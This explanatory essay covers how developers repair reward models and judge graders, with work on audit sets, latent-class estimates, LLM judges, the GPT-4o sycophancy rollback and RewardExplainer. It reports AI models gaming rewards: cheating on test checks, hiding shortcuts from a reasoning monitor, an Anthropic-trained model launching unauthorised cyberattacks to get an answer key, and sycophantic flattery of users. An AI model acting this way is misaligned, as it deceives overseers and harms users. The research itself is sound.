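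*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with hacking, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

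### Why audit answers cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the policy after training. They ask whether the true quality of its answers has risen, and whether any *spurious* feature other than the one the developer targeted has shifted. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to quality once the other features are taken into account.

| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
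|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right-hand cell if we use TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. A contaminated success is the easiest result to mistake for a clean success, because the policy improves overall while acquiring a new bias that later training may amplify. The classification can also depend on the audit set, because a developer who measures the original bias on different answers will apply a different correction.

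A typical repair uses the audit set to estimate how many points the reward model awards per unit of length, then subtracts that many points for each unit of length in a response. When the developer checks the repaired model on the same audit set, the estimated reliance on length must be zero, because the developer chose the correction to make it zero. The developer therefore learns nothing from this check about what will happen in training.

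Lamparth and colleagues proved that better audit statistics would not solve the problem. Four cases can share the same audit set, reward model, repair and true reward, and differ only in the starting model, so every score calculated from the audit answers is identical in all four. Yet after training, one is a successful repair, one a contaminated success, one a substitution and one an overcorrection.

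A small example shows how this can happen. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. Suppose the features follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated there. With β = 1, rewarding length raises the average of every feature by that feature's correlation with length. Removing the reward for length undoes those increases:

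| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate and less confident, so the old reward for length had been encouraging accuracy and discouraging overconfidence as a side effect. The audit answers come from a different source and are the same in every row, so they don't show these correlations.

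The theorem holds even if the developer has "access to the true reward", meaning the true score of every audit answer. It covers accuracy, measures of bias, and the EPIC and STARC distances when they are calculated on the audit set. But a developer who could find the true score of any answer, including those outside the audit set, could check the trained policy by scoring its answers.

The proof also depends on the starting model varying while the audit set stays the same. A public benchmark meets this condition because many developers apply it to many starting models. This helps explain why the reward models with the highest scores on RewardBench 2 trained Tulu policies so badly. A developer who instead draws the audit answers from their own starting model could in principle weight each answer by exp(score/β) and calculate what the trained policy will be like. In practice, the calculation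 can miss rare answers, such as the one-in-a-million answer that comes to dominate the policy.

Repairing a reward model usually changes the scale of its scores, which alters the trained policy. Even with a single starting model, a test that checks only the order of the scores will miss the change in scale.

### What to measure after training

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. The comparison requires the true quality of both policies' answers and the average of every spurious feature. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The result specifies what a developer should measure, but it doesn't provide a way to measure true quality or list the spurious features.

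Correctness can stand in for quality on questions with known answers, as it did on TriviaQA, but messages of condolence have no such substitute. The list of features is a problem for every task, because a policy can always exploit a feature that nobody thought to track. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method can rule out substitution only among measured features.

They recommend testing a repaired reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run, on at least two starting models from different families. They also recommend that developers report changes in length, confidence and flattery, along with the scale of the scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

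Lamparth and colleagues applied part of this test to two published repairs, using five reward models and best-of-N selection. One method, which adjusts scores for length after the reward model has been trained, reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the whole test set. But the training formula compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher on a set of general requests, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers. On school mathematics problems, the repair strengthened the same four models' bias towards longer answers. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected solutions fell by 3.6 points.

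The researchers also surveyed 30 published repairs. In five of them, including the two the researchers had retested, true quality fell in at least one reported setting. Another 12 papers measured trained or selected answers and reported an improvement, but did not report enough about other spurious features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. So none of the 30 papers had enough evidence to certify a clean repair. Many of the repairs may have worked well, but the survey does not estimate how many.

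These results reveal a gap in the argument that criticism needs a prior standard. A developer could fix true quality scores for an audit set in advance, and those scores would be independent of the reward model in all three senses. They would still not be enough to show that a repair had worked, because that depends on the trained policy's answers, which do not exist until the policy has been trained. The developer can decide beforehand how to collect and judge those answers, for example by promising to show 500 of them to people who have not seen the scores, but cannot write down the verdicts in advance.

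### Checking answers during training

Mistakes in a grader can have effects beyond the tasks it grades. In August 2026 Anthropic reported training a large model on 80 production environments (training tasks with their own graders) that the company knew were exploitable. The model learned to exploit them and then behaved much worse in simulated tests, for example by carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks to obtain an answer key. Yet it appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaviour would not have earned a reward, so an audit using only such tests would have missed the problem. Writing separately about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe, and said it was working to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

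Reward hacking is less common in some recent models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models did so more than 10% of the time. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to hack the reward many times a day.

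A developer can check some of the policy's answers during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programming tasks with a weaker check that a policy could cheat, for example by supplying its own test function. The problem's real test suite was a stronger check, but the researchers treated it as too resource-intensive to run on every answer. They started with a policy that was already cheating in 24% of its answers and ran the test suite on about a third of the answers that passed the weaker check.

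Li and colleagues' results depended heavily on which answers they checked. The training algorithm generates 16 answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only one of the 16 passes the basic check, the algorithm reinforces it almost four times as strongly as it would if eight had passed. A cheating answer therefore distorts training most when few others in its group pass. When Li and colleagues checked those groups first, cheating fell to almost nothing within about ten training steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and they used about twice as many checks.

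The score given to answers caught cheating also mattered. In this set-up, a pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every passing answer in a group had cheated, lowering their scores to 0.5 would give all the valid attempts the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Li and colleagues gave caught answers −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, which discouraged cheating as strongly as a pass would have encouraged it.

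This method applies a standard fixed in advance to answers that nobody could have listed in advance. It assumes, as Li and colleagues state, that the stronger check is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. That is reasonable for a good test suite that the policy cannot alter. For an essay, though, the stronger check would probably be another model judge, and the policy that refused to write an essay had learned to produce exactly the answers that such a judge got wrong.

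## Judging graders when there are no agreed right answers

Nobody has a test suite for an essay or a message of condolence, as they might for a program that cheats. Medical researchers often face a similar problem. They may have to compare a new test for an infection with an older, unreliable one, because nobody can establish for certain which patients are infected. Statisticians responded with *latent-class* methods, which treat each patient's true infection status as a hidden category and estimate the error rates of several tests from how often the tests agree. A developer can use the same methods to estimate the error rates of graders.

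### Error rates from agreement alone

Suppose several judges each mark answers as good or bad. The developer doesn't know what share of the answers are actually good, how often each judge passes bad answers, or how often each judge fails good ones. With three judges, that makes seven unknowns.

Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no verdicts, and the developer can count how often each occurs. The eight frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven of them carry separate information.

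| Judges | Separate frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With a single population, three is the minimum number of judges needed to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for doing this in 1979. A year later, Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease. That gives six independent frequencies for six unknowns, which are four error rates and two rates of disease. For graders, the two populations could be answers from two policies.

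A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose that each judge is right equally often on good and bad answers, and that the judges' errors are independent. Judges A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a_A and a_B are their accuracies, their rate of agreement c satisfies

2c − 1 = (2a_A − 1)(2a_B − 1).

Suppose graders A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a_A − 1)² = 0.64, where a_A is A's accuracy, so 2a_A − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, without any labelled answers.

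The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Three judges who are usually wrong can agree just as often as three who are usually right, so the developer has to assume that the judges do better than chance. The developer also has to assume that their errors are independent *given the truth*, meaning that if A wrongly fails a good answer, B is no more likely to fail it too.

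### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose that B and C learned from the same data and now always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. A is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. A then agrees with each of the others on 66% of answers, while B and C agree on 100%. The formula gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C, and 66% for A. A developer who trusted these estimates would discard the best judge and keep the other two. The estimates fit the data perfectly, so the developer could not detect the mistake from the verdicts alone.

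A fourth judge gives the developer six more frequencies than the calculation needs, which can be used to check whether the judges are independent. The check can reveal two judges that copy each other, but not a mistake all four share. Latent-class methods find whatever hidden yes-or-no quality best explains the judges' agreement. If every judge mistakes confidence for accuracy, that quality will partly be confidence, much as BIPM's working standards agreed on a mass that was drifting.

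In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge one another's work. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had all 14 decide which feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the 14 models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

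Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which made this weakness easy to miss. A validator that correctly classifies 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones is right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than a program that approves everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

A majority vote helped little, rejecting just 19.2% of invalid feedback. That figure suggests that the validators' errors were far from independent. If each of the 14 had independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, seven or more would have caught the same item only about 4% of the time. Missing verdicts may explain part of the difference, but the validators probably also noticed the same obvious faults and overlooked the same subtle ones.

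Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four validators objected. This caught 30.9% of invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of valid feedback. But they needed the human labels to find the best number.

### Ranking policies with a judge of unknown accuracy

Often a developer mainly wants to know which of two policies is better. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when a judge's scores rank policies correctly even though nobody knows how accurate the judge is. Their theorems require each judge to treat all policies alike, so that its chance of passing a bad answer, for example, doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. They don't require different judges to make independent errors.

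If a policy writes good answers at a rate g, and the judge passes good answers at a rate t and bad ones at a rate f, the share of answers that pass is

f + g(t − f).

A policy's pass rate rises with g, the share of its answers that are good, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. One judge is therefore enough to rank any number of policies on a yes-or-no scale. Suppose a judge passes 96% of good answers (t) and 75% of bad ones (f), roughly the rates of Jain and colleagues' validators. It would pass 93.9% of the answers from a policy whose answers are 90% good, and 91.8% from one whose answers are 80% good. The judge shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 2 but keeps the order.

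Suppose the worse policy has learned to write bad answers that the judge passes 90% of the time instead of 75%. Its pass rate rises to 94.8%, and it ranks above the better policy. Training a policy against a judge encourages this, so the assumption is least safe in the setting where developers would most like to use it. The policy that wrote refusals instead of essays would have violated it badly.

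Even when the ranking is right, you can't tell from the pass rates how good the policies are. The same rates of 93.9% and 91.8% would result if 5% and 10% of the answers were bad, instead of 10% and 20%, and the judge passed 54% of bad answers instead of 75%. Adding judges and policies doesn't remove this ambiguity. Jain and colleagues had 196 pass rates, one for each combination of writer and validator, and only 42 unknowns, but they still needed some human labels to fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water did for thermometers. With labels for five models' feedback, their method estimated the share of valid feedback with an error of at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule.

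Judges may also treat their own answers differently. Vossler and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no ranking can still be recovered when they do, given at least two judges and four policies. This case remains relevant to current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models and found that judges' preference for their own answers had strengthened, while their preference for longer answers had weakened.

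The guarantee disappears once a judge can give three or more different scores. Imagine a judge that gives 100 answers from each of two policies a score of 1, 2 or 3. The first two rows show the scores it gave. The last two show the true scores if the judge is right about every 1 and 2 but gives half of the answers that deserve a 3 only a 2:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
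| Policy A, as scored | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Policy B, as scored | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Policy A, if the judge is too strict | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Policy B, if the judge is too strict | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.2 |

A is better if the judge is perfect, but B is better if the judge is too strict, even though the judge was equally strict with both. Collecting a million more scores would not show which is the case. Vossler and colleagues proved that this problem can arise with any number of judges, so a developer who asks for marks from 0 to 9 needs some prior knowledge of how the judge uses the scale.

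They suggest varying the assumptions about the judge's accuracy to see whether the ranking changes. Rankings were fairly stable on some of the five benchmarks tested, including GPQA and the summary dataset SummEval, but not on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. This test at least shows a developer how much a ranking depends on trusting the judge.

### How much a verdict tells you

Agreement rates flatter a judge that approves everything when most answers are good. An alternative is to measure how much one verdict helps to predict another verdict on the same answer. The usual measure is *mutual information*,

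I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where X and Y are the two verdicts and the sum covers every combination of them. It is zero when knowing X does not change the odds of Y. Applied to Jain and colleagues' task, with the human experts' verdict as Y, it reverses the order that accuracy gives:

| Validator | Accuracy | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92.5% | 0 |
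| Recognises 96% of valid and 25% of invalid feedback | 90.7% | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recognised 83.8% and 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.036 |

The second verdict can come from an ordinary reviewer who makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. They make every judge's verdicts less informative, but a judge whose verdicts are only a noisier copy of another's still cannot score higher than that other judge. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to written judgements. It uses a language model to estimate how much one review of a research paper helps to predict another reviewer's comments on the same paper.

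Shared errors are a problem here too. If a judge and a reviewer both like long essays, each one's verdict helps predict the other's, whether or not the long essays are better. The measure also can't distinguish a judge that is always wrong from one that is always right. Both provide the same amount of information, because anyone who knew that the first judge was always wrong could reverse its verdicts.

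### Verdicts that change when they shouldn't

A critic can also test a single judge by changing something that should make no difference, as Regnault did with the glass of his thermometers. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers in which one really is better, and it reverses its verdict on 30% of the pairs when the critic swaps the order of the answers. The judge is wrong in exactly one of the two orders on each of those pairs, and it is either right both times or wrong both times on each of the others. Its error rate across both orders therefore lies between 15% and 85%. In general, a judge that reverses its verdict on a share d of the pairs has an error rate between d/2 and 1 − d/2.

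If a judge never reverses itself, the same formula gives a range of 0% to 100% for its accuracy, so it could pass the test while being wrong about every pair.

Recent models are still sensitive to order. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models that shifted more tended to agree less with human researchers, so consistency was a useful clue to quality in this test, though it proves little by itself.

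Baig and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders before scoring it. This is a sensible way to reduce bias in a measurement, but it also guarantees that the final verdict doesn't depend on order. A developer could do the same with any judge and report that it had passed the order test, even if its choices were bad.

With a reward model, a critic has to reword the answers instead, and people may not agree on which changes are neutral. Replacing "died" with "passed away" in a condolence message doesn't change the facts, but some mourners would find one version kinder.

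### When several verdicts are defensible

The calculations so far assume that every answer has a right verdict, even if nobody knows it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study tasks where this assumption fails. Two people may disagree about whether a comment is toxic because either the comment or the word "toxic" is ambiguous. Developers usually ask several people for a yes or no, combine their replies into one gold label, and choose the judge that matches those labels most often.

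Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this *forced choice* from a *response set*, in which a rater marks every verdict they consider reasonable. They describe a forced choice as the result of two steps:

O = F(E θ*).

Here θ* describes which sets of verdicts raters would endorse if they were careful, and E describes their slips of attention. F describes how they pick one verdict when they think more than one is reasonable, and O is the distribution of forced choices the developer sees. Very different values of θ* can produce the same O.

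For example, suppose 100 people rate two comments. For the first, 60 think only "toxic" is reasonable and 40 think only "not toxic" is. For the second, 20 think only "toxic" is reasonable, while 80 would accept either verdict and split evenly when forced to choose. Both comments get 60 votes for "toxic" and 40 against, so both get the gold label "toxic". If a judge calls both comments "not toxic", 60 people reject its verdict on the first but only 20 reject its verdict on the second.

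This can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. Raters tend to call ambiguous comments toxic to be safe, so the gold label for all 40 is "toxic". One judge gets 50 of the clear comments right and calls all the ambiguous ones toxic, so it matches 90 gold labels. A second judge gets all 60 clear comments right but calls the ambiguous ones harmless, so it matches only 60. A developer using the usual method would pick the first judge, although it made ten indefensible errors and the second made none.

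Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge that the usual methods selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable verdicts. The researchers measured performance partly by practical results, such as whether a judge would filter out the same comments as human raters. That comparison requires deciding how many raters must consider a comment toxic before it counts as toxic, which they describe as a matter of policy.

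A developer can collect the missing information by asking for response sets, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The "maybe" option relies on raters not choosing it just to avoid thinking. Guerdan and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that all raters are equally prone to slips.

Under this approach, a grader is wrong when its verdict falls outside what careful people would accept. The engineer could still criticise a reward model for preferring a cheerful list of tips for grieving to a plain message, if hardly anyone would defend the list. If a third of bereaved readers found the list comforting, the criticism would be much weaker.

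### What 77% agreement means

Baig and colleagues chose a task on which graders were likely to disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

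At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one had appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, the gold label is that one researcher's preference.

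To estimate how well other researchers would do, they used scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These people favoured the same proposal as the first researcher in 77% of 85 pairs. The models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest and none of the others clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 5 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs overlap.

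One interpretation of the 77% agreement is that the two researchers are equally accurate and err independently. If each has accuracy a, the formula for agreement gives (2a − 1)² = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54, so each is right about 87% of the time. About one gold label in eight would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only about 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time.

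The 77% figure has other possible interpretations. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share mistaken views, in which case their labels could be right much less than 87% of the time. If neither proposal in a pair is better, the 77% measures how widely these researchers share the same tastes.

The recorded discussions suggest that the researchers disagreed for several reasons. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, because both researchers found it confusing, or because someone did not know of earlier work. A more careful or better-informed reader could avoid these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which an experiment could eventually settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, so both verdicts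 may be defensible.

The comparison between people and models is also less direct than the headline figures suggest. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had revised their labels after talking to each other, while the models had no chance to do so. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. The schedule allowed the researchers only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

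Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would match about half. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured whichever proposal answered the question better, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average. The low scores on these pairs therefore came at least partly from models applying a different criterion rather than being unable to tell the proposals apart.

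In November 2026, Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that once a shortcut in the benchmark is removed, scores have been declining over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have fallen below chance. One explanation he offers is that the models have a different philosophy of research and that the gold labels are a matter of opinion. A score well below chance would support the idea of a different philosophy, because a model has to distinguish the proposals to disagree with the researchers so consistently, but it wouldn't show whose philosophy is better.

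To find that out, someone would have to carry out the proposals and compare the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) partly does this by measuring research taste through experiments instead of opinions. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, another AI system carries them out, and the model's score depends on how much computation it needs to match the best human expert's result. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the experts, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This does not contradict the low scores on TASTE, because TasteVal gives every model the problem to work on. It does not test whether a model can judge which problems are worth studying, which was one of the things the ten researchers could not agree on.

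## Finding faults that nobody had listed

A critic who swaps the order of two answers already suspects that order affects the judge, and a developer who penalises length knows that the reward model scores long answers higher. Someone had to think of each fault before anyone could test for it, and a grader may have others that nobody has thought of.

Criticising a reward model for an unlisted fault requires discovering that it favours some feature of an answer and judging that it should not. Software can do much of the discovery, but "this reward model prefers numbered steps" is only a fact about the model until someone gives a reason to object to that preference.

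### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had tested this change and several others separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes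 the researcher John Schulman's related suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model through its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

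Some expert testers who talked to the model also said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, and chose to release it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

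The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback it had just trained the model on. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Short tests also miss delayed reactions. Someone may enjoy being told to quit their job and regret it a month later, after the test has ended. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

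### What the testers went by

OpenAI already had a written standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but it had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI says that its testers had "internalized the Model Spec" and also relied on judgement and taste. Its account doesn't suggest that they reached their complaint by applying the rule against sycophancy. If they had, they would probably have named sycophancy as the problem.

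The testers were therefore particularists of a kind, since they trusted their reactions to particular conversations without having a rule to cite. But the engineer who compared two messages of condolence could say what was wrong with the worse one, whereas the testers could say only that something was wrong. Their discovery was incomplete until after the release, when people could judge the model's behaviour against the Model Spec and see how it might harm someone who was angry or distressed.

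Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. OpenAI later agreed that it should have given the testers more attention. But one correct hunch is little evidence of how reliable they are. Lambert points out that models in development often seem weird, and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, or whether anything is.

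Suppose 2 out of 20 proposed updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about both of them and about 6 of the 18 sound ones. Their unease is justified in 2 cases out of 8, or 25%. That is well above the 10% of all updates that are faulty, so unease would be a good reason to test for longer. But a company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would mostly be cancelling good ones. These false alarms are easy to overlook afterwards because a company has little reason to publish an account of a sound model that a tester disliked. The testers' remark that the new model was "slightly off" was also vague enough to fit almost any later problem, and would have seemed just as perceptive if the model had turned out to be dull or rude.

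A company could test how reliable such hunches are by asking testers to record, before each release, how worried they are and which answers worry them, and then counting how often problems followed. The record would be fixed in advance even though nobody had named the fault.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already made a public test called syco-bench. Sycophancy became a listed fault within days, but testing for it will not detect the next fault that nobody has listed.

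A later fault was ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of it in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It also says that employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately.

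People objected to how often goblins appeared and where. A goblin is fine in an answer about folklore, but readers could see that the goblins added nothing to an answer about software. Readers could judge this without a rule about goblins, which nobody would have thought to write.

### Explaining scores by editing answers

Goblins are odd enough that people notice them, but a reward model's slight preference for formal wording could go unnoticed for years. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find such preferences by comparing answers that a reward model has scored.

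The explainer reads a pair of answers and proposes a *mechanism*, a short description of something that the higher-scored answer does and the lower-scored one does not. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The mechanism passes if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the second's.

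For example, one prompt asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scored answer rambled and did not open with a clear denial. Adding an opening statement that cattle cannot fly raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In the higher-scored answer, moving the denial from the start to the end of the explanation lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. The reward model therefore seems to give higher scores to answers that open with a direct reply.

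He and colleagues used the results of these edits to train the explainer further. For one reward model, the share of the explainer's mechanisms that passed in both directions rose from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o reached 36% without this training, and an older method that chose from a fixed list of attributes reached 21%. A single pass is only modest evidence, because a change of any size counts and 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random.

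Edits can also change more than the editor intends. In one example, the editing model was supposed to add a request for the user to clarify which type of wave they meant. It replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this request, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Some of that rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

To look for faults, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if the reward model preferred the answer that people rejected and the mechanism passed both edits. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining mechanisms, which left six. The researchers illustrate them with a user whose model was 68% accurate before an update and is now expected to be about 70% accurate, varying by about 2 points from run to run. The user asks what to expect, and the plain answer is around 70%.

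| Mechanism | What it does to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the 70% figure in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Changes "expect" to "anticipate" and "around" to "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Recites the earlier 68% and the update before answering |
| Scope broadening | Brings in other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
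| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

The search does not separate good preferences from bad ones. On 100 other pairs, the same method found 15 general preferences in this reward model, including some that most users would welcome, such as those for direct answers and step-by-step solutions. The verdict on the six depended on people's choices and on GPT-5.5's opinion about which mechanisms were superficial.

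Those choices give the verdict some support. They show that readers disagreed with the reward model about a pair, and the edits show that a feature raises the model's scores, but neither shows that the feature caused the disagreement. If padding adds 0.3 points to an answer that won by 3, the reward model would have chosen that answer without the padding.

The last mechanism in the table shows why someone must still look at the answers. Adding "80–90% confidence" makes the answer worse because the user's question gives no basis for it. But mentioning the 2-point variation between runs would improve the plain answer. Whether a preference for numerical uncertainty is a fault therefore depends on whether the numbers are sound or invented.

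He and colleagues then tried to remove the biases they had found. GPT-4o rewrote answers that people had rejected so that they displayed one of the mechanisms, and a second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answers were still better. The researchers retrained each reward model on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones. For comparison, they retrained another copy on the same total amount of ordinary data. Both tests in this table measure whether a grader resists misleading features:

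| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

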